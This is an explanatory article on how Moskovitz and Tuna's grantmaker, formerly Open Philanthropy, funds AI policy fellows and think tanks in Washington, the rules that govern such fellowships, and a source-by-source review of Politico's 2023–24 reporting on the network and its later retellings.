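# Funding disclosure and the exposés of philanthropy-backed AI policy networks

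## Who pays for AI policy staff in Washington?

Private philanthropy pays the salaries of some people who work on AI policy in the US Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. The best-known funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple who give through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the arrangement as an influence network, and politicians and AI companies have since taken up the subject. Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants, so its critics and defenders largely rely on the same records.

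### The couple, the foundation and the grantmaker

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. In 2011 he and his wife, Tuna, were starting a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted advice on how to use it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, they went to GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, and the two groups began a joint project to look beyond the proven global health charities that GiveWell recommended. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and now has more than 150 staff.

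Good Ventures has no staff. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Tuna chairs, works out where the foundation's money should go.

This division of labour matters to anyone tracing a grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator finds a possible recipient, usually spends one to three months on the case, and writes it up for senior colleagues, who decide whether to back it. Coefficient generally does not pay the grant itself. It recommends the grant to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner, which makes legal checks and sends the money. Partners include Good Ventures and two public charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. The two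 charities offer donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends gifts), which make the public record harder to follow. More than 99.5% of the grants conditionally approved by Coefficient's leadership have been funded, so the decision is in effect made before the formal giver reviews the grant.

Coefficient's staff now also serve other donors. Tuna said that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from people other than her and Moskovitz. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in its report on the name change, noted that most of the outside money had gone to global health, which suggests that the AI grants still depend heavily on the couple.

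### Why the money goes to AI risk

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many prioritize catastrophic risks, including the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy was close to the movement from early on and has funded it directly.

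In an essay on its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that it chooses causes by three tests: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much good additional funding could do). It argues that AI companies will spend too little on safety because the rewards of building a more capable system come quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. A donor with no product to sell, it says, can fill the gap. The grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was very small.

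That argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which no one can measure directly. The essay acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less illuminating when the goal is to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, and that staff then rely more on qualitative comparison. Tuna told Stanford that she did not fully feel the urgency of the AI work at first, but came to feel it as she watched the technology advance and trusted the colleagues closest to it. Several researchers interviewed by Politico considered the risks speculative and a distraction from harms that AI already causes.

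In the interview, Tuna described three kinds of AI safety work that Coefficient funds: tests of what the most advanced systems can do and journalism about them; technical and policy safeguards, including work at think tanks; and a "talent pipeline" of people who go on to work in government, civil society and academia. The fellowships are part of this pipeline. Tuna also said that one strength of philanthropy is that it faces fewer constraints than governments, which must justify decisions to voters, or businesses, which answer to shareholders. That argument is harder to make for funding staff inside a legislature than for funding vaccine research.

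### Why offices accept free staff

Members of Congress run their offices on fixed allowances, and the same few aides cover every subject. Congress also gave up much of its in-house technical advice when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Executive agencies have more people but struggle to fill some technical jobs. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, gives information technology as an example of a "hard-to-fill" field.

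Outside groups have filled part of the gap for decades by paying specialists to work in government for a year or so. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programmes from learned societies in chemistry, geophysics, child psychiatry and education research, as well as the American Association for the Advancement of Science's large programme. The closest parallel in technology is TechCongress. Its founder, Moore (2021), described its work in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* as placing computer scientists and engineers with members as policy advisers. It has placed 123 fellows, 30 of whom became full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. The host office pays nothing, and ethics rules forbid it to contribute, according to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*.

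So privately paid fellows are common in Senate offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit at the centre of the 2023 reporting, differs from most of these programmes in that it focuses on AI and biotechnology and started inside a funder with strong views about both.

### How a Horizon placement works

The fellowship first ran under Open Philanthropy's own name. The grant page for the first cohort (Open Philanthropy, 2022) lists 15 fellows, their hosts and a total of $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022. Ten fellows went to think tanks and research centres and three to executive departments or agencies. Only two went to Congress, one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The total is about $191,000 per fellow, though it also covered the cost of running the programme. Some of the money went directly to fellows and some to their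 hosts.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the people who ran that first round worked as consultants to the funder until they could set up a legal entity and pay salaries themselves. Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot founded Horizon as a separate nonprofit in 2022, and it began operating in 2023, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon. Levine said the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even during the consultancy period. Both statements can be true, since a funder can create an organisation and let others choose the fellows.

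Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reposts the notice for the 2027 cohort, which describes Horizon's current procedure.

1. **Application.** Candidates had until 30 August 2026 to apply. They need expertise in a technology but no policy experience, and they choose a track: executive branch, Congress or think tank.
2. **Selection.** Horizon uses written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026.
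3. **Training.** From January to March 2027 the cohort trains remotely and part-time in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.
4. **Matching.** In April and May fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and rehearses interviews, and the host decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.
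5. **Placement.** Work usually starts in the summer. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, and the host organisation supervises and directs the work.

Pay depends on experience. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000, serve for six months, and can work only at think tanks. Fellows earn $130,000, and senior fellows, a level added this year, earn at least $190,000. Both serve for 12 months, with the possibility of a second term. Fellows at every level also receive $20,000 in stipends for benefits and professional development.

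Horizon controls who enters the pool, what they learn first and whom they meet, but it has no formal say over the work they do in their placements. In an interview with the Chronicle, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon said that the fellow and the host choose the work, and that it later provides occasional check-ins, career advice and help with finding a permanent job. Any influence is therefore more likely to come from selection and training than from instructions sent to a Senate office.

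The programme has grown quickly from 15 fellows in 2022. It now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to a recruitment notice that Binghamton University reposted in July 2026. The notice says that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including posts in the State and War Departments and on a national commission that studies biotechnology and security. The 90% figure is Horizon's own and combines government jobs with other policy jobs, so it does not show how many former fellows are now on the public payroll.

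Three think tanks come up repeatedly alongside Horizon, and all three have received grants from Open Philanthropy for work on AI. RAND is a large research organisation with long-standing ties to the government. Its chief executive in 2023, Jason Matheny, also served on a trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main backer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank. One of the Open Philanthropy grants supported its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. RAND and CSET have also hosted Horizon fellows.

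### What the law allows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal executive agency borrow an employee from a state, local or tribal government, a university or certain other bodies. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), part of the online code of federal regulations, sets out the detailed rules. A nonprofit can qualify if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The host agency itself certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by two more. The employee must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the lending organisation.

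The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the side that benefits most should pay the larger share, with exceptions for organizations that cannot afford it. By that principle, a nonprofit that pays the whole salary would seem to be the main beneficiary, but no one involved describes a fellowship that way. OPM also warns agencies against offering permanent jobs to people on assignment and against using the scheme to help people change careers, while Horizon advertises its fellowship as the start of a career in public service. These warnings presumably don't cover a fellow who applies for a government job after the assignment ends. Each agency keeps its own written agreements and no longer has to send them to OPM, so a researcher studying how these conditions work in practice would have to contact each agency separately.

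Federal conflict-of-interest law bars people on assignment from taking part in a matter in which they, their close family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest.

Politico reported that the 1970 Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. This appears to be wrong, or at least incomplete. The statute's list of federal agencies that may take part, as published on govinfo, includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but no member's office or committee. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, so the text does not entirely exclude congressional offices. But a senator's personal office would not normally be called an agency, and both chambers have their own rules that permit fellowships without the Act.

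Since 1977 the House has barred its members from taking private money or in-kind services to run their offices. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The sponsor must be independent of the office and willing to declare its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows, but a 1990 letter from the committee bars them from raising money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

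The Senate has a similar test. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) guide for office administrators expressly allows foundation-paid fellows and leaves the supervising senator to judge whether the programme is mainly educational. The office must file a report on each of these fellows at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. The report states the amount and source of the outside pay, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

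Both chambers also restrict what a fellow may work on, but the rules fit Horizon badly. Under the House manual, a fellow should have no duties that bring the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit. For example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may join the staff of the Science Committee if she keeps away from legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Senate rule, as POGO quotes it, concerns the interests of the "company or industry" that provides the money, though it also covers the appearance of a conflict. Horizon is neither a company nor an industry, and fundsforNGOs reports that it accepts no corporate funding. Its first patron wanted the government to take certain risks seriously, and the drug company example is little help in deciding whether an AI safety bill would "benefit" a sponsor of that kind. Tim Stretton of POGO took the strict view in 2023 that fellows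 should stay off any issue on which their funder has a specific policy interest. That would rule out most of the job for a Horizon fellow whom a senator had taken on to work on AI.

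## What did the first exposés allege, and where did their facts come from?

Brendan Bordelon, who covers tech industry lobbying for Politico, published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023. Over the next four months, Politico ran stories about RAND's role in a presidential order on AI, the culture of effective altruists in Washington, and two AI safety groups that had just registered their first lobbyists. Most of the facts in the first article were already on the websites of Open Philanthropy and its grantees. The December stories relied more on insiders, and other outlets retold the series in stronger language.

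### The offices and the sums

Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's main lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Bordelon identified other current and former fellows in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET.

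Institutions received the larger sums. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for what Bordelon described as research on AI risk, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. CSET received $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, received $5.2 million in late 2022, some months before it organised a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". With the nearly $3 million for the first cohort of fellows, these grants come to about $121 million. CSET accounts for four fifths of that total. The fellows account for little more than 2%, although the article opens with them and draws most of its force from them.

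Bordelon also set out the funder's personal and financial links to OpenAI and Anthropic, on which part of the case depends.

### Four different complaints

The people Bordelon interviewed objected to four different things, and an answer to one of them can leave the rest standing.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said it was "all kind of hidden" and feared that Congress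 would adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them.

Venkatasubramanian compared the network to the one that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had built in Washington. According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Politico had also reported in spring 2022 that Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid the salary of a man working at the White House science office who became its chief of staff. The story of a technology billionaire paying for government staff was therefore familiar well before anyone applied it to Open Philanthropy.

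Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from the ways AI systems already show bias, spread misinformation, and weaken copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian added that Congress rarely returns to a technology issue once it has acted, so it may only ever deal with whatever it discusses first. Disclosing who funds the fellows would not resolve this complaint, which depends on how likely the catastrophic risks are and whether attention to them displaces attention to other harms. Bordelon's evidence of displacement was expert opinion, with no count of hearings, bills or staff time, and RAND's spokesman disputed that any displacement was happening.

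On conflicts of interest, Tim Stretton of POGO said that fellows should not draft bills or brief members on subjects where their backers might gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress. That description is a stretch, because Horizon is not an AI company. It fits only if the ties between Horizon's funder, Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI and Anthropic give the funder an interest in the outcome similar to the industry's, which Open Philanthropy denied.

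Raji argued that only some companies could comply with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether that prediction is true does not depend on who funded the advocates or why. Bordelon reported evidence for and against it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it in June because it looked "like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the richest companies most.

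The complaint about the agenda is in tension with the one about licensing. Bordelon opened with the fear that a focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from rules that constrain technology companies, but a licensing requirement would itself constrain them heavily. Critics can hold both views if they think, as Raji and Venkatasubramanian seemed to, that the leading firms would welcome the burden because it would fall harder on their competitors. Much of the case then depends on a disputed forecast about competition, which neither grant records nor interviews with critics can settle.

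### Where the money figures came from

Bordelon gave most of the sums without naming a source. Nearly all of them match pages that the funder or the recipient had published.

According to Open Philanthropy's page on its $5.5 million gift to RAND, Matheny had set the money aside for a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need on emerging technology and security. Bordelon wrote that the grant was for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of the focus area under which the funder filed it. Later in the article, he described it as money "to research existential AI risk", but the page doesn't describe it that way. Both of his descriptions leave out the training programme. The omission is odd, because a second scheme for training policy staff would have strengthened an article about staffing. The programme was hardly obscure,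 since the page on Good Ventures' own site is titled *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

The RAND total was also too low, at least according to later records. Open Philanthropy later listed the biosecurity gift at $14 million instead of $10 million, perhaps because it had added money. Another entry, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, records $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the article. That entry may not have been online when Bordelon was writing. But in February 2024 Politico still put RAND's 2023 grants at "more than $15 million," though the three entries total $30 million.

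Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a long page in the grants database, gives the amount of the original CSET award and the reasons for it. The funder wanted to inform policies that could affect how AI turns out in the long run, and it thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents. It also listed its doubts, including that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early and do harm. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* also publicised the grant.

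The $42 million is harder to match to the database, which lists grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August, but none of $42 million. The figure appears in an announcement by CSET, which named Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in the student newspaper The Hoya. CSET also said proudly in its announcement that its former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress, and that current staff were serving as fellows in both branches. Two years later, Politico treated much the same facts as evidence of an influence network.

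The $5.2 million figure for the Center for AI Safety rounds the $5,160,000 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Bordelon missed a second grant, of $4,025,729, which Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* dates to April 2023, the month before the extinction letter. The funder had therefore awarded the letter's organiser about $9.2 million by the time the letter came out. Almost all of the article's financial facts came from the public record, and a more thorough search of it would have produced larger numbers.

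### What the public record showed about the fellows

In 2022 Open Philanthropy published short biographies of the first cohort, with the office or think tank each fellow was joining. Bordelon drew on the biographies on Horizon's website for later fellows, one of which disclosed the OpenAI job of Blumenthal's fellow. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also identified Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder in a profile published when Horizon was a year old. Anyone who looked could have connected the fellows to the money in an afternoon. This weakens the charge of concealment but doesn't refute it, because a senator or lobbyist dealing with a fellow may never think to look. Skaggs's call for full disclosure makes most sense as a concern about people in that position.

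The evidence about what fellows did at work was much thinner. Bordelon wrote that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, and he cited an Open Philanthropy page that mentions "drafting legislation". The page was a call for applicants to the first cohort, with a September 2021 deadline. It listed the ordinary duties of congressional staff, from research to preparing for hearings, to help candidates choose a track. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept a version of the page online. The page is relevant because it shows what the funder expected fellows to do, but it is not evidence that any particular fellow wrote any particular bill.

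Bordelon had to ask the offices what their fellows worked on, and the answers made some placements look less important. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy and was focused on a biotechnology commission. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, and had since become a permanent employee. Photographs from inside a Senate forum on AI in September, which was closed to the press and public, showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. The photographs are evidence that the fellows had access to an important meeting, but not of what they said there, if anything.

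### Did the programme select for belief?

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. Bordelon contrasted this with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, and it also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Bordelon noted that the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. The document may have been the list of frequently asked questions mentioned in the 2021 call for applicants, in which case it was public all along.

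Better evidence had been available since 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. The announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, gave the aim as growing the community of people who work where US policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now.) In a question-and-answer thread, *AMA*, the organisers wrote that one difference between them and TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science was that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. A reply in another thread, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, reproduced the application form's prompts, including one about how the applicant's interests and plans aligned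 with Open Philanthropy's goals.

A programme that asks that question on its form is selecting partly for agreement. But this form was for the first cohort, which the funder ran under its own name, and it does not show what Horizon was doing by late 2023.

The first cohort's biographies suggest that agreement was preferred but not required. Three of the 15 fellows had worked at research centres devoted to existential or long-term risk. A fourth had organised for Data for Black Lives, one of the civil rights groups that Politico presented as a counterweight to the network. A fifth had studied algorithmic fairness and went to a project on equity in civic technology. Raji told Bordelon that the network was "so homogenous in their ideology", but that description does not fit the last two fellows well.

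### What took a leak

One document in the October article was clearly private. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the proposal kept quiet because it was not final.

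The email is the article's strongest evidence for the charge of concealment. A RAND scientist was circulating a plan for legislation in the same month that RAND received $5.5 million from a donor concerned about the same risks. The public could see the grant, so the email reveals a hidden proposal rather than a hidden funder. The timing doesn't show that the grant produced the proposal, because Alstott had already shared a detailed licensing scheme with about 40 congressional staff by 19 April, and work on it was probably under way before the money came.

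The table traces the main facts. Where Bordelon named no source, it gives the public record that matches.

| Fact in the October 2023 article | Source | Public beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The first cohort cost nearly $3 million | Grants database: $2,869,940 | Yes |
| RAND received $5.5 million and $10 million | Grant pages; the second later read $14 million | Yes, though the $10 million no longer appears |
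| CSET received $55 million | Grant page; Georgetown University | Yes |
| CSET received $42 million | CSET's announcement; the database has different figures | Yes |
| The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million | Grants database: $5,160,000 | Yes |
| Blumenthal's fellow came from OpenAI | Biography on Horizon's website | Yes |
| Congressional fellows would help draft legislation | The funder's 2021 page for applicants | Yes |
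| The fellowship sought people who shared the funder's interests | Google document of August 2022 | Probably; similar wording was on a public forum |
| Two fellows attended a closed Senate forum | Photographs taken inside | Unclear |
| What fellows worked on in each office | Statements from Senate and committee staff | No |
| A RAND scientist circulated a licensing plan | Private email, which RAND confirmed | No |

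Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, would not disclose how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million, saying the number was "in flux". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing bill, and Rounds's office did not reply.

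Tax filings later disclosed some of the funding. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million for general support in 2023, according to Granted AI, a website that compiles foundations' returns. That is about four times the cost of the first cohort. But the return could not appear until 2023 was over, and by then Politico had moved on to other parts of the story. No funding record could have shown who was working on Blumenthal's bill.

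### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write it. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter, carried an interview with him about the story two or three days later. Some of the RAND staff who shaped parts of the order had joined from the Biden administration the year before. Bordelon had also obtained a recording of an internal meeting at which other RAND employees worried about its work on AI. According to the newsletter, some employees feared that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy.

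How much RAND wrote was in dispute, and a later letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee posted on its website, recounts both versions. Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, while a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Agencies and legislators routinely ask think tanks for recommendations, but someone who supplies draft text chooses the definitions and thresholds that others then have to argue against. An AI researcher told Politico, in a remark that Liberty Nation quoted, that RAND had moved from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions first instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities.

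For this story, the grants database showed only that RAND had taken Open Philanthropy's money that year. It could not show who drafted Section 4, and no funding disclosure would. The recording shows that some employees were uneasy about the donor, but their unease is not evidence that the money changed the text. A simpler explanation is that Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and knew the people who were writing the order. Matheny's interest in the subject was also much older than the grants to RAND. In 2019, Open Philanthropy cited his unusual attentiveness to the risks of emerging technology as a reason for backing CSET.

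Bordelon conceded some of this in the newsletter. He said that moving from the White House to a think tank with close government ties was not necessarily uncommon, that he understood Open Philanthropy's grants often came with few conditions beyond the subject, and that even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the risks. He thought the harm came from the money being hard to refuse, so that people who doubt the focus on existential risk avoid saying so on the record, and think tanks repeat one another until the subject becomes "an echo chamber".

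This version of the complaint about a skewed agenda is better than the October article's because it doesn't need a funder who gives orders. It is also difficult to test, because the evidence for it would be things that people decided not to say.

### The culture clash

Politico's other long December article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, came closest to offering such evidence. It drew on more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers, several of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing funds from groups linked to effective altruism. One called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Another said that policymakers had come to take existential risk for granted because they had heard about it so often, and had skipped the research that asks whether the risk exists. The requests for anonymity are some sign that these researchers were afraid, but readers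 cannot weigh who was speaking or what grants the speakers might themselves have been competing for.

One critic, the Rutgers University biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell, gave her name and described her own experience at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an Open Philanthropy grantee. She said her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on catastrophic biological risks and were explicit that the aim was to win more of the funder's money. The centre answered that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016. Both accounts could be true, since an institution may emphasise an existing interest more when a donor shares it. Connell's account is the most direct claim in these articles that the grants changed what researchers worked on, but it concerns biosecurity, not AI.

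Much of the rest was social description, including a group house in Northwest Washington, polyamory, a habit of going by three initials, and the view of some observers that the movement is a cult. These details have no bearing on whether the policy advice was sound or the funding improper, but they probably did more than any grant figure to establish the image of outsiders arriving in the capital.

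The article's own sources disagreed about the effect of all this money. Its opening described effective altruists as "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach AI. Yet Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist who thought the funding "overwhelmingly lopsided", had heard that they were struggling to get through to people who found them arrogant and out of touch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with some influence on AI, was not sure that the threats were real, but he noticed that hardly anyone came to him about bias in facial recognition. His observation is more useful than most of the expert opinion in the series because he is a legislator describing what he was being lobbied about.

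### The first registered lobbyists

In February 2024 the coverage moved from fellowships to open lobbying. Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy had both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. The Center for AI Policy wanted AI developers to be liable for severe harms and to need permits for high-risk systems. It also wanted regulators to be able to pause projects in an emergency.

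Lobbyists have to register and report their spending, so this story could draw on those disclosures as the October article had drawn on the grants database. Disclosure also made concealment a much weaker complaint, because a registered lobbyist has a named client and a declared subject, which is roughly what Skaggs had wanted for the fellows. Bordelon still called the move into lobbying "an escalation", and critics told him it was a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition.

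The sums were small. The two safety groups together spent less than $200,000 in a quarter. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023). The comparison is loose because the companies lobby on much more than AI, but the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of imprecision.

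The story also grouped two nonprofits with two donors, Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, without making clear who had paid whom. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs Lightspeed. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists $1,866,559 to cover about a year of the centre's operations. An exit grant is a funder's last payment to an organisation it has decided to stop supporting. Open Philanthropy had therefore already decided to end its support when the centre's lobbying began, but a reader of the February story would have taken it for a continuing donor.

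Later in 2024 Politico reported that the balance had shifted away from the safety network, which the October 2023 headline had described as taking over Washington. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Lieu, now co-chair of the House task force on AI, said that being scared of advanced models was not enough reason to legislate.

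### How the wording hardened

The phrase "billionaire-backed network" fairly described the funding. Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion, and the grants connected the organisations. Later retellings mentioned the billionaires without the original qualifications.

Four days after Bordelon's October article, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had quoted people who thought the arrangement was hidden, but he had not called it covert himself, and much of his evidence came from the funder's website. Lazzaro also left out Horizon and wrote only that senators had "Open Philanthropy-funded" fellows. This omitted the separation between funder and fellowship that both organisations insisted on and Bordelon had reported. Lazzaro also repeated without comment Bordelon's doubtful claim that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act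 covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

Conservative outlets went further. Politico had reported Raji's worry that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help lock in the advantages of the largest firms. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* said she contended that Open Philanthropy was pushing for licences *because* they would lock in those advantages, an accusation of motive that Politico had not attributed to her. The Daily Caller News Foundation described fellows as "embedded" in departments and committees, while Bordelon's October article had described them as "working" there.

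Coverage of RAND had similar problems. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents", which goes beyond the drafts and recommendations in the reported dispute. Liberty Nation complained that the administration was relying mainly on "one tech company", apparently meaning RAND, which is a nonprofit research organisation.

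Politico's own language also grew stronger. In October it described more than a dozen fellows, but by the end of December it was describing "a small army" of effective altruists, and *DC vs. Silicon Valley* used "embedded" as well. The reported funding grew more than the reported number of people. In October Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on researchers at think tanks, which was if anything too low, since his own figures for CSET and RAND exceed $110 million. The December article described a network of congressional and agency staff "financed by hundreds of millions of EA dollars". The fellowship's records show nothing close to that amount. The first cohort's $2.9 million and Good Ventures' $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023 total less than $15 million, and part of that paid for people at think tanks. The larger figure makes sense only if it includes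 grants to research institutions, which employ far more people than the fellowship and mostly do not place them in government offices.

One later account, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, was no harsher than the earlier ones. It covered some of the same people and reported Senator Ted Cruz's allegation that AI companies were steering federal policy from the inside. It also cautioned that officials' ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated their opinions.

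## How did the funder, the fellowship and the think tanks reply?

Open Philanthropy, Horizon and the three think tanks all replied to Politico on the record in October 2023. Most of them said that donors do not decide what fellows work on or what researchers conclude. That is probably true, but the critics were more worried that the donor had picked people who already agreed with it, and that Congress did not know who was paying. The replies answer the charge that a billionaire was dictating Senate bills, which few of the critics had made.

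### How separate was Horizon?

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered the charge of concealment mainly by saying that the funder had played no "active role" in choosing, training or placing fellows.

Whether Levine's statement is accurate depends largely on the meaning of "active". In a public question session in 2021, Open Philanthropy named Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI policy, as "the Program Officer for this fellowship" and described the other organisers as a team helping the funder to run it. *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page for the second round, required the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy to agree to any second term. These facts are compatible with Levine's statement, since a programme officer can approve a budget and leave the interviews to consultants. But the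 funder set the programme's aims and, at least on paper, could veto an extension.

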